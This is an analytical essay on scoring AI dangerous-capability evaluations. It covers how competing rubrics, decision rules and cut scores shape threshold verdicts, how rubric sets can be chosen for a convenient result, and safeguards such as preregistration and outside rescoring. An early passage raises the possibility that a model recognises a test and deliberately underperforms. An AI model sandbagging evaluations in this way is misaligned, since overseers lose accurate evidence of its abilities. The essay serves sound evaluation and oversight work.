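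Even a random sample of rubrics would not amount to twelve experiments, because all twelve score the same ten transcripts. If the model was lucky in one attempt, that luck affects the results under every rubric. Short and colleagues warn that such overlap can look like robustness when an analyst is repeatedly testing the same variation in the data. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory, to safety tests. The theorem implies that relabelling or aggregating a result cannot add information about the model. A new rubric may capture something in the transcripts that the old one missed, but only new attempts can add evidence beyond those transcripts. If a model recognises the test and deliberately underperforms, a possibility Kaur takes seriously, its scores may drop under every rubric.

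To turn a split into a probability, we need to know how often a dangerous model would produce that split and how often a harmless one would. Kaur measures evidence by the ratio of the two. If both kinds of model would cross the threshold under eight of the twelve rubrics equally often, the ratio is 1 and the split is no evidence either way. Estimating the ratio would require models whose abilities were already known, all scored under the same twelve rubrics.

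### Keeping the chosen rubric, or counting votes

The simplest rule is to keep the rubric chosen in advance and report the other results beside it. This preserves the test's error rate and stops anyone from switching rubrics after seeing the scores. But the verdict keeps every flaw of that rubric, and it doesn't change even if the other rubrics give a different result. A developer could follow the rule and still publish a table in which eleven of twelve rubrics contradict its verdict.

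Following the majority gives the other rubrics some influence, but the verdict then depends on which rubrics the evaluator listed, since near copies of one rubric each count separately. Many poorly justified specifications can outnumber a few good ones, a problem Del Giudice and Gangestad warn about. The rule also treats a missed danger and a needless safeguard as equally bad, because a simple majority decides either way.

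### Treating any crossing as a crossing

A cautious developer might act as soon as one reasonable rubric puts the model over its cut score. This invites false alarms. Suppose a model is truly below the threshold, and each of twelve rubrics has a 5 percent chance of wrongly putting it above. If the rubrics err independently, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46 percent.

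Rubrics that score the same transcripts do not err independently. If each of twelve rubrics has a 5 percent chance of error, the chance that at least one errs would be about 46 percent if their errors were independent, and 5 percent if all twelve always gave the same verdict. Real sets lie between these two figures. If the scores are normally distributed and every pair of rubrics correlates at 0.8, the chance is about 16 percent.

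Using several rubrics also makes it harder to miss a dangerous model. Suppose each rubric alone misses 30 percent of dangerous models, and the correlation is again 0.8. The table shows the results for 1,000 hypothetical models, 100 of them dangerous.

| Rule | Harmless models that get needless safeguards (of 900) | Dangerous models missed (of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| One rubric chosen in advance | 45 | 30 |
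| Majority (at least 7 of 12) | about 28 | about 30 |
| Any crossing | about 146 | about 9 |

The majority rule misses as many dangerous models as a single rubric does, because the rubrics are so similar that they mostly make the same errors. Acting whenever a model crosses the threshold under any rubric prevents 21 misses but adds 101 false alarms. It is the better rule here if a miss is more than about five times as bad as a needless safeguard.

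For a single decision, the standard rule for unequal costs appears in *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026), where it governs approvals in factories. Adapted to this case, the developer should go ahead without stronger safeguards only if

probability that the model has crossed ≤ cost of needless safeguards / (cost of a miss + cost of needless safeguards).

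If missing a dangerous capability is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, safeguards are warranted once the probability of danger exceeds 5 percent. Nobody can state this ratio precisely, because it means weighing a possible catastrophe against delayed products and blocked research. But anyone who thinks a miss is much worse than a false alarm should demand safeguards well before danger becomes more likely than not.

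Statisticians can limit false alarms by making each test stricter. With twelve independent rubrics, lowering each one's false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.43 percent brings the overall rate back to 5 percent. *PIMAX* offers a more refined correction for regressions, which lets researchers pick a specification after seeing the results and gives a lower limit on how many specifications show a real effect. In a threshold decision, though, false alarms are the less harmful error. Correcting for them makes the threshold harder to cross under each rubric, so the developer misses dangerous models more often.

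Acting whenever any rubric shows a crossing has two other faults. One badly designed rubric is enough to trigger action, so the list of rubrics needs strict vetting. The rule also gives the developer a reason to keep the list short, because adding a rubric can create a crossing but can't remove one.

### Weighting rubrics by their fit to the threat

The remaining rule gives more weight to the rubrics that best match how harm would occur. An argument for it comes from psychological measurement. Del Giudice and Gangestad consider four measures of one trait, where two correlate with the trait at 0.60 and two are unrelated to it. The equally weighted sum of all four correlates with the trait at only 0.55, less than either good measure alone. By the same formula, the two good measures together reach about 0.73. Rubrics that measure something other than danger would likewise make an average worse,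 however many there are.

The difficulty is choosing the weights. Return to the twelve specifications, and suppose the evaluator considers it 80 percent likely that the threshold calls for the mean and 20 percent likely that it calls for the best attempt. Suppose also that the gate has an even chance of being right and that the three sets of weights are equally plausible. Two of the three ungated means cross, none of the gated means do, and every best attempt does. Leaving aside the sampling error in the scores, the probability that the correct specification puts the model over the line is

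0.8 × 1/2 × 2/3 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.47.

Unlike the survival share, this figure is a probability, but only because the evaluator supplied probabilities. Changing the weights from 80 and 20 to 70 and 30 raises it to 0.53. That small shift in opinion would change the verdict of an evaluator who acted only above one half. If the limit were 5 percent, both figures would exceed it, and the evaluator would require safeguards with either set of weights.

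Weighting can still show whether any weights that an informed person might choose would justify going without safeguards, even though it can't show whether the model has crossed the threshold. The developer should set the weights before it knows the scores, so that it doesn't choose the ones that give the verdict it wants.

### Ruling out and ruling in

Disagreement between rubrics has different consequences in rule-out and rule-in evaluations. In a rule-out evaluation, if one sound rubric puts the model over the cut score, the developer can no longer use the test to argue that the model lacks the ability, but the developer hasn't shown that the model is dangerous either. In a rule-in evaluation, disagreement means the developer hasn't shown that the model is dangerous, though it may be.

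This is why harsh and lenient rubrics suit different purposes. Suppose a lenient rubric passes 99 percent of dangerous models and 50 percent of harmless ones, while a harsh rubric passes 20 percent of dangerous models and 1 percent of harmless ones. Both score the same transcripts, and any model that passes the harsh rubric also passes the lenient one. The last column below is calculated for a model that had a 10 percent chance of being dangerous before the test.

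| Result | Chance if dangerous | Chance if harmless | Probability of danger afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosses under both | 20% | 1% | 69% |
| Crosses under the lenient rubric only | 79% | 49% | 15% |
| Crosses under neither | 1% | 50% | 0.2% |

Failing under the lenient rubric almost rules out the dangerous capability, and passing under the strict one is strong evidence for it. Passing under the lenient rubric but failing under the strict one (the middle row) raises the probability only from 10 to 15 percent. A developer that reports only "below under our strict rubric" is citing a rubric that most models with the dangerous capability would also fail.

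Kaur finds that the value of a negative result varies similarly in tests for harmful answers. Kaur compares a model that has a given rate of harmful answers with one that has half that rate, each tested with 520 prompts. If the higher rate is 1 percent, finding no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as finding exactly one. If it is 0.1 percent, finding exactly one provides 1.7 times as much evidence as finding none, because a test of that size would often find none in either model. An evaluator therefore needs to ask how often a dangerous model would have scored above the threshold before relying on a verdict of "below".

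### When one choice explains the split

Sometimes the disagreement depends mostly on one scoring choice, as it did in the twelve specifications with the choice between the mean and the best attempt. Counting the specifications on each side can't settle such a disagreement, because the two options measure different things. Short and colleagues suggest running a separate multiverse for each option.

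The evaluator then has to work out which option matches the threat. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) argues that thresholds for misuse should start from expected harm and an explicit model of how the harm would happen, including the conditions under which the developer releases the AI. Those conditions affect whether the mean or the best attempt matters more. Anyone who downloads the AI can run it thousands of times, so the best attempt matters more if the user can recognise a good answer. The mean matters more if the AI runs only on the developer's servers and the developer closes suspicious accounts after a few requests.

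The policy may not be detailed enough to settle the disagreement. Gekker and colleagues want a capability threshold to be clear enough that experts who look at the results agree whether the model exceeds it. One of their example thresholds requires a model to succeed 10 percent of the time at producing code that spreads through a computer network and causes damage. Because this threshold is a success rate, the evaluator knows to aggregate results by counting successful attempts. If competent experts can't agree whether a threshold calls for the mean or the best attempt, the developer should fix the threshold before arguing about the model. The developer also needs a rule for the current model in the meantime. The more worrying reading is the better default, because missing a dangerous capability would do more harm than a false alarm.

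A clearer threat model won't resolve every disagreement between rubrics. When small changes to several rubric choices each reverse the verdict, the most likely explanation is that the score is close to the cut score.

### What policies do with borderline results

Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in force from May 2025, the company could deploy a model if its abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, or if it had passed one and the stronger safeguards were in place. A model near a threshold did not meet the first condition, so the policy in effect required the company to treat unresolved doubt as a crossing. This is why Claude Opus 4 received the stronger safeguards without a finding that it had crossed a threshold.

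This protects the public but leaves the factual question unanswered. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that its own uncertainty made its case for industry-wide action weak. It had supported a long laboratory trial to get better evidence, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

In the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic explains that under its rewritten policy it still has to address whether a model has crossed each threshold. But it will put less emphasis on "rule-in" and "rule-out" and more on the overall level of risk with safeguards in place. It may discuss a threshold in less detail where safeguards already keep the risk low. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, and applied strong classifiers and access controls regardless.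 Disagreement between rubrics matters less under this approach, as long as the safeguards work.

The new approach also makes the reasoning harder to check, because an outsider can rescore a test with a fixed cut score but can't recalculate an overall argument in the same way. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) acknowledges that the company can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers for a strong argument that the risk is contained, but admits that people may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

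Google keeps its thresholds and adds earlier ones. The *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "critical capability levels" for severe risks and, since April, "tracked capability levels" for significant risks that may appear sooner. It also sets "alert thresholds" to flag that a model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If Google judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may update the alert threshold. Updating is reasonable when the threshold was set too low, but a developer under pressure could also use it to postpone action.

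The any-crossing rule would suit this kind of alert. The developer could announce that if any vetted rubric puts a model over that rubric's cut score, it will run more attempts and consult more experts, but keep the most burdensome safeguards for stronger evidence. A false alarm would then lead to some weeks of extra work rather than a restricted product. Manufacturers do something similar with guard bands, which are margins near a tolerance limit. When a part's measurement falls within the margin, they don't accept the part on that measurement alone.

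Proposals for intermediate warning levels extend the idea to a series of steps, each tied to a particular obstacle, such as how much time the model saves a biologist or how often an expert has to correct its work. The highest biological thresholds describe a whole chain of work, from design to use, but evaluators can ethically test only parts of it. They need good evidence on nearly every part to conclude that a model has crossed the threshold, while one weak or uncertain part is enough to defend concluding that it hasn't. An honest evaluator will therefore tend to conclude that it hasn't. The case for intermediate warning levels is that each requires evidence on only one part of the chain.

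Anthropic suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds, with lighter safeguards, may make sense for automated AI research. Each added threshold would need its own rubric and cut score, so there would be more chances for rubrics to disagree. But each disagreement would matter less, because crossing one threshold would change the safeguards only modestly.

A developer can also tie a duty to a condition that is easier to establish than whether a model has passed the threshold. When it became hard to rule out that its models had passed the threshold for automated research, Anthropic committed to writing a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5. This duty applies whether or not a model has passed the threshold, so the report is required even when rubrics disagree.

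### When the verdict rests on expert judgement

Many decisions now depend less on scores than before. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview reached the top of many of its most concrete tests, so the company relied more on noisy performance trends and staff impressions of the model. For chemical weapons, two experts probed the model and gave qualitative findings. Google likewise expects its assessments to involve "some level of subjective analysis".

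Rescoring one test is worth little if the test hardly influences the experts' judgement. Suppose a verdict of "below" holds under all twelve rubrics, but the experts would have reached the same conclusion if the verdict had been "above". The perfect survival share then shows that the test result is stable but adds nothing to confidence in the decision. Before paying for a rescoring, the developer can ask the decision-makers to write down what they would conclude from the opposite result. If their conclusion would be the same, the money is better spent on whatever would change their minds.

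The developer can vary who makes the judgement, though it has no weights or gates to change. Several groups of experts could review the same evidence and reach their conclusions separately, without knowing the company's. If they disagree, each group can state which piece of evidence or reading of the threshold led to its answer, much as a specification curve shows the choices behind each result.

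External review under Anthropic's current policy comes fairly close to this. Reviewers receive a nearly complete version of the company's risk report and publish their disagreements and reasons. The company must arrange a review only when a report covers a model past the threshold for automated research and the public version omits important information. Its oversight trust can request one at other times. Reviewers also start from the company's analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from a group that had seen only the transcripts and test results.

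## How far the check protects against rubrics chosen for their result

A developer whose model is close to a threshold could try several rubrics in private and publish the one that puts the model below it. Rescoring should make this harder. If the report has to give the verdict under every reasonable rubric, readers will notice that the convenient one is an exception.

Somebody still has to decide which rubrics are reasonable, so a party that can no longer choose a single rubric for its result can choose the set of rubrics instead. In the twelve-specification example, the model is below the cut score under four specifications and above it under eight. A party that published only the four could report "below" in 4 of 4, while one that published only the eight could report "crossed" in 8 of 8. Both results would have a survival share of 100 percent, and neither party would have stated anything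 false.

### Choosing the set

One remedy is to require a complete grid, meaning every combination of the listed options. This exposes the party with the four specifications, because its list includes late-heavy weights without a gate but omits equal weights without a gate. But that party can still get a unanimous result from a complete grid by leaving out whole options. If it always uses the mean and the gate and varies only the weights, the scores are 28, 32.5 and 37, and the model is below the threshold in all three.

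A developer could select from the listed weights, gates and aggregation rules in 51 ways that leave a complete grid of at least two specifications. Five of these grids give a unanimous "below", 19 give a unanimous "crossed", and the other 27 show disagreement. Requiring the grid to include the original specification would rule out the five "below" grids, since the original puts the model above the cut score. This requirement gives little protection if the developer could also choose the original after seeing the scores.

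The clearest published demonstration comes from tests of whether algorithms treat racial groups equally. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2023), in *One Model Many Scores*, trained 61,440 versions of a system that predicts who has public health insurance, then scored each version in 28 ways without changing its predictions. The 28 ways combined two methods of comparing groups, the choice of whether to leave some groups out of the test data, and seven test populations. On a scale from 0 (perfectly fair) to 1 (completely unfair), the best and worst scores differed by at least 0.9 for 94.5 percent of versions. One version with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the default method and 0 under another.

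Simson and colleagues use the term "fairness hacking" for choosing a method because it gives a favorable result. Their figures probably overstate how much a careful developer could gain this way, because some of the options are hard to defend. For example, Simson and colleagues strongly discourage leaving out minority groups, and included that option to show its effects. They recommend publishing the full results and warn against searching the grid for the best score.

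Such a search takes little effort. *The Many Worlds of Analysis*, from a book on multiverse methods, reports that an ordinary computer can run 1,000 specifications in seconds and about 100,000 in an hour. An analyst can therefore see every result before deciding which options to list. Rohrer and colleagues suspect that researchers may also leave out a whole multiverse, like any other robustness check, when it does not support their conclusion. In *Meta-analyzing the multiverse*, Olsson-Collentine, van Aert and colleagues used 211 samples from large replication projects in psychology to study selective reporting of multiverse results, which can inflate effect sizes and false-positive rates.

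None of these works reports a case of someone rigging a specification set. A set can also shrink for innocent reasons. Gringras, for example, varied far fewer choices than the registered plan listed, and readers could see this because the paper disclosed it.

### Incentives under each decision rule

Which set of rubrics is convenient depends on how the developer turns disagreement into a decision. The table covers the four rules discussed earlier, for a case where the developer wants "below" and a critic wants "crossed".

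| Decision rule | What helps the developer | What helps the critic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the rubric chosen in advance | A lenient main rubric; the rest of the set has no effect | A strict main rubric |
| Majority | Many versions of the rubrics that give "below" | Many versions of the rubrics that give "crossed" |
| Any crossing | As few rubrics as possible | As many rubrics as possible |
| Weight by fit to the threat | High weights on rubrics that give "below" | High weights on rubrics that give "crossed" |

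("Lenient" here means lenient towards the developer, so such a rubric gives the model fewer points.)

A developer can easily change the majority verdict by adding specifications. In the example, eight of twelve specifications cross the threshold. Suppose the developer adds three more ways to average the ten attempts: the median, the mean without the highest and lowest scores, and the mean without the highest score. Each sounds sensible, and each adds two specifications that cross and four that don't. Now 14 of 30 cross, so the majority verdict has changed from "crossed" to "below" although the transcripts are the same.

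Under the any-crossing rule, the developer gains by leaving choices out. In *Forking paths in financial economics* (2024), each further choice that researchers left open widened the range of results by about 42 percent on average, though by less when the range was already wide. At that average rate, three open choices make the range nearly three times as wide. The figure describes test statistics in finance and may not hold for rubrics, but adding options can only widen the range or leave it unchanged.

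For the same reason, reporting the range is a good defence against padding. *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results* (2018) proposes a "hacking interval", the range of results that reasonable analysts could reach with the same data. In the example, the interval runs from 28 to 100, and adding more averages cannot shrink it. However, this version of the interval requires an explicit list of valid choices, so including a single bad rubric can widen it, and leaving out a valid one can make it too narrow.

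*How Robust are Robustness Checks?* (Prallon, 2026) offers a related measure for regressions. Its "robustness radius" describes how far the results of the checks differ from the main result, allowing for sampling error and for the overlap between analyses of nearly the same data. If someone adapted it to rubrics with a common scale, a developer could compare the radius with the model's distance from the cut score. A model eight points below the cut score, with a radius of five, would stay below it under all the checks. Unlike a survival share, the radius should not make a result look more secure when the checks include near-copies of the same rubric.

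### Which rubrics count as reasonable

A developer can also hide a warning by adding rubrics that measure the wrong thing. If two sound rubrics put the model above the cut score, and the developer adds 18 that mostly reward clear writing and all put it below, the developer can report that 90 percent of the rubrics showed no danger. Del Giudice and Gangestad's sorting of decisions should prevent this, but the sorting depends on judgement, and people with different interests may sort differently.

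The earlier dispute in political science was over this issue. The sociologist Katrin Auspurg criticized the large multiverse that Michael Ganslmeier and Tim Vlandas had run. According to LMU Munich's *New PNAS Letter by Prof. Katrin Auspurg* (2025), she argued that a few thoughtful models are a better test than billions of regressions.

Ganslmeier and Vlandas (2025), in *Reply to Auspurg*, answer that researchers disagree about what counts as justified. For example, scholars of democracy use several competing indices, and the choice of index can change which causes of democratisation seem to matter. Narrowing the set first therefore risks hiding the sensitivity that the analysis was meant to find. They add that over 65 percent of the results in Auspurg's own restricted set were not statistically significant. But a result can miss significance simply for lack of data, so this figure is weaker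 support than it seems.

Both sides have a point about rubrics, since a developer can dilute a warning by admitting every rubric or remove it by admitting only those it considers justified. Replication Index's *Assumption Checking Prevents Assumption Hacking in Multiverse Meta-Analyses* (2025) suggests a partial solution, which is to test a method's assumptions before counting its result alongside the others. It discusses methods for combining studies, some of which estimate the average effect across all studies and others only across those with significant results. If effects vary between studies, the two kinds of method should disagree, so their disagreement is not a sign of fragility. An evaluator could similarly check whether each rubric scores known good plans above known bad ones, and drop those that fail. This would settle some disputes with evidence, but not whether a novice could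 repair a missing step.

### What a multiverse is good for

Rohrer and colleagues distinguish three uses of a multiverse: criticising a finding, persuading readers that a finding is right, and working out the right answer under real uncertainty. They are most comfortable with using it for criticism. A critic doesn't need to know what the original researchers tried in private or intended, and neither does an outside reviewer of a threshold decision.

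A developer that publishes a multiverse to show that its model is safe is using it to persuade, which can work when the results are nearly unanimous. Rohrer had earlier used a specification curve to argue that birth order has little effect on a range of narrow personality traits, and for almost all of them the vast majority of specifications found no significant difference. But a reader who rejects the choice of specifications has no reason to be persuaded, however many there are. Rohrer and colleagues also worry that the number of specifications itself creates false certainty, because criticising one analysis already takes some effort and criticising hundreds, each of which can have its own faults, may be impossible.

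Each researcher may end up with their own multiverse of analyses, which is a problem if the method is used to find the right answer. Rohrer and colleagues urge readers not to take the method too seriously, but still consider it a valuable reminder that any analysis could have been different.

The best reply is that critics can dispute and extend a disclosed set of rubrics, while a report with one rubric and one score hides the fact that there was a choice and gives them nothing to recount. In the political science dispute, Auspurg could remove the models she thought unjustified and recount, and Ganslmeier and Vlandas could then argue about the numbers in her smaller set. In the dispute over teenagers and technology, a second team ran its own specification curve on the first team's datasets. Neither dispute ended in agreement, but both showed readers which choices the conclusion depended on.

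This defence assumes that critics can get the data. The social scientists could, but few people outside a developer can read transcripts of dangerous-capability tests. A table of twelve verdicts without the underlying scores is easier to dispute than a single verdict, but critics still cannot use it to work out the verdict under another rubric.

### What rescoring cannot reach

All the rubrics in a set can share the same flaw. In one of the ten published studies that Gao and Xiao re-analysed, 91 of 192 specifications supported the original conclusion, a fairly good result. But 90 of those 91 also showed an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. The fault was in the comparison between the groups. A separate test revealed this fault, which counting specifications could not do because nearly all the supporting ones shared it.

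Repeating the grading does not reveal a rubric's blind spots either. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) had a model insert 13 types of error into answers to medical questions to test whether rubric grading would detect them. It reports that hallucinations, meaning invented facts, exposed blind spots in the evaluation. When the researchers regraded the complete set on another day, none of the values changed significantly. A rubric that doesn't cover an error will miss it again. Scores can also be misleadingly stable when the judges barely respond to the rubric.

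Rescoring also uses the existing transcripts, so it doesn't test the choices the developer made before they were produced. The developer decided which tasks to set, who took part, how long they had, and how much effort to put into elicitation, which means finding the prompts, tools and settings that bring out a model's full ability. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that weak elicitation can lead evaluators to seriously underestimate what a model can do.

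Suppose the developer in the example had used a poor prompt and all ten attempts had stopped after step A. The scores would be 25, 10 or 40 depending on the weights, and zero with the gate. The mean score would equal the best score. All twelve specifications would put the model below the cut score of 50, for a survival share of 100 percent. Testing badly is therefore the easiest way to get a robust "below", and a developer might do it unintentionally.

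The choice of participants matters in the same way. In Anthropic's virus-protocol trials, the control group given four days scored higher than the one given two, which affects the uplift ratio. Rescoring the two-day protocols under another rubric cannot show what the same people would have written with more time. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their own method likewise cannot recover unrecorded decisions about data collection or establish that a study measured the right thing.

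### Fixing the set before the results

The simplest safeguard is to publish the set of rubrics before anyone can know which ones give the result they want. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed format for reporting evaluations, asks evaluators to register a protocol publicly after developing a test but before running it. The protocol covers thresholds, decision rules, permitted deviations and how well the evaluators expect the model to do. For a rubric multiverse, the protocol would also need to list the options for each scoring choice, the reasons for excluding others, and the rule for adjusting the cut score from one rubric to another.

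Registration prevents a developer from choosing the set of rubrics after seeing the scores. It protects less against a developer that has already scored its previous model under every candidate rubric. The new model's transcripts will probably resemble the old ones, so the developer can guess which rubrics will give favorable results and register those.

Rubrics also sometimes need to change once evaluators see what models write. The International Network says evaluators may refine a rubric on early outputs if they document each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results. A developer can do this and still freeze its rubrics before the test if it revises them on pilot transcripts and only produces the transcripts that count after the freeze. It may still need to correct the rubrics later. Anthropic published both its old and new marks for critical failures when it lowered the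 mark from 4.5 to 1.8, so readers could apply both to the next model. A developer that revises a registered set could likewise report the verdict under the old set and the new one.

### Rubrics from independent or opposing experts

Developers could let outsiders write the alternative rubrics, and there is good evidence that independent experts would write varied ones. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* took one claim from each of 100 published studies and gave the data to at least five analysts per study. Only 34 percent of the re-analyses matched the original result within a set tolerance. Rubric authors might agree more or less than these analysts did, but a developer that received nearly identical rubrics from five experts would have reason to question how independent the experts were.

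The experts should finish their rubrics before they see anyone else's. In a pilot study, Gao and Xiao had 150 AI agents analyse the same financial data. Written reviews by other agents barely changed the spread of results. Showing the agents the five top-rated reports reduced the spread by 80 to 99 percent among those using the same type of measure, but mostly because the agents copied the reports. On one question, 87 percent of the agents that had measured trading volume in dollars switched to counting shares, while 68 percent of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. People may imitate less readily than these agents, but a draft from the developer's own team could still bias everyone who reads it towards its choices.

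A stronger check could have two opposing experts write the rubrics. One would write the rubric most likely to show danger and the other the rubric least likely to, with both limited to rubrics that a competent colleague would accept. The gap between their verdicts would show how much the choice among acceptable rubrics can change the result. Uuk and colleagues did something similar by working out what a conservative and a generous rater would conclude, but the same team imagined both raters. Real opponents would have a reason to look for options that the other side had missed.

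Someone must still decide which proposed rubrics to admit, and this person can influence the result more than the people who wrote them. For one paper, Gao and Xiao's validating agent required a significance test based on the study's random assignment, and none of the 180 specifications passed. A second AI model ran the same procedure but chose another defensible test, and 38 percent passed. A developer that invites opposing experts but can reject their rubrics keeps most of its control over the result. Publishing the rejected rubrics, with the reasons, would let readers judge whether the vetting was fair.

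Experts also share blind spots. Specialists who trained in the same laboratories may all overlook the same shortcut, and the developer usually chooses and pays them.

### Publishing the scores on each criterion

If a developer has to release each transcript's score on every criterion, readers can calculate the results for any option left out of the official set, so omitting one achieves little. In the example, the party that published only four specifications would have had to release the scores needed to calculate the other eight. Amazon's published percentages already allow this on a small scale, as the recalculation of its reliability criterion showed.

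Publishing the scores is probably the strongest protection for the effort it takes, but it covers only what the judge scored. A developer that knows it will have to publish them could also divide the criteria in advance so that no recombination produces a verdict it doesn't want.

Some scores may be unsafe to publish, since a table that names the steps could show an attacker where a model is most useful. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada advises evaluators to withhold details that could enable misuse or undermine the test. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) suggests that developers give such details to an independent third party, such as a government AI institute, and print that party's statement in the report. The statement could also cover a multiverse analysis, in which the institute would run the alternative rubrics on the full scores and report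 how many changed the verdict.

### Rescoring by outsiders with the transcripts

Outsiders who can read the transcripts can write new criteria, use another judge, and check whether the original marks were right, which published scores alone don't allow. They don't need to rerun the model, which is often impossible. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders could not reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the system card. Some depended on internal testing software, proprietary methods or very large computing budgets. The analysts found similar practices in the reports they reviewed from OpenAI and Google.

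Regrading with a different judge is a sensible first step. *Thumb on the scale* (2026) recommends that a program score everything it can check mechanically, that a judge score the rest, and that the report state how much of the final score came from the judge. If there was only one judge, the report should also give the share of rulings that change when a model from another developer grades the same items. Evaluators can calculate this share from logs they already have, so a developer could add it to its next report. However, it tests the judge, not the rubric, and even a small share of changed rulings could reverse a verdict near the cut score.

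Reviewers still depend on the developer for the material. They need the log of every run, including discarded ones, since a developer could otherwise remove awkward attempts before handing over the rest. They also need enough time to finish before the release. They can often spot weak elicitation in the transcripts, for example when attempts end early or the model refuses, but they can't correct it without access to the model.

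Having outsiders fully rescore every test would be expensive and is rarely necessary. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) ties the right mix of outside work partly to how close a model is to a capability threshold. A different rubric is also most likely to change the verdict when a result is near a cut score, so reviewers could concentrate on those results. The developer should not be the only one to decide which results are near the cut score, because that also depends on the rubric.

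### What official guidance asks for

Governments have begun to agree on how to run evaluations, but they agree less on how to report them. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, describes a preliminary consensus from a meeting of the International Network in San Diego in December 2025. According to UK AISI, participants did not settle how much evaluators should share about tests of dangerous capabilities, or how flexible report templates should be.

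In guidance published in 2026, the network's ten members ask evaluators to use the same criteria, rubrics and graders for every model they compare. A multiverse is compatible with this if every model gets the same set of rubrics. The members also ask evaluators to check automated scoring against human judgement on a representative sample, and to examine the grader for bias. They note that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to be reproducible and valid both within the test and outside it.

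These are useful requirements, but a developer could satisfy all of them with one well-documented rubric. The guidance does not cover uplift studies, assessments that need specialist expertise, or the interpretation of results. Threshold decisions about biological and chemical weapons rely heavily on such studies and assessments, so the guidance helps least where the choice of rubric is hardest to check. Evaluators could register their set of rubrics, as *Evaluation Cards* proposes for thresholds and decision rules, but this remains voluntary.
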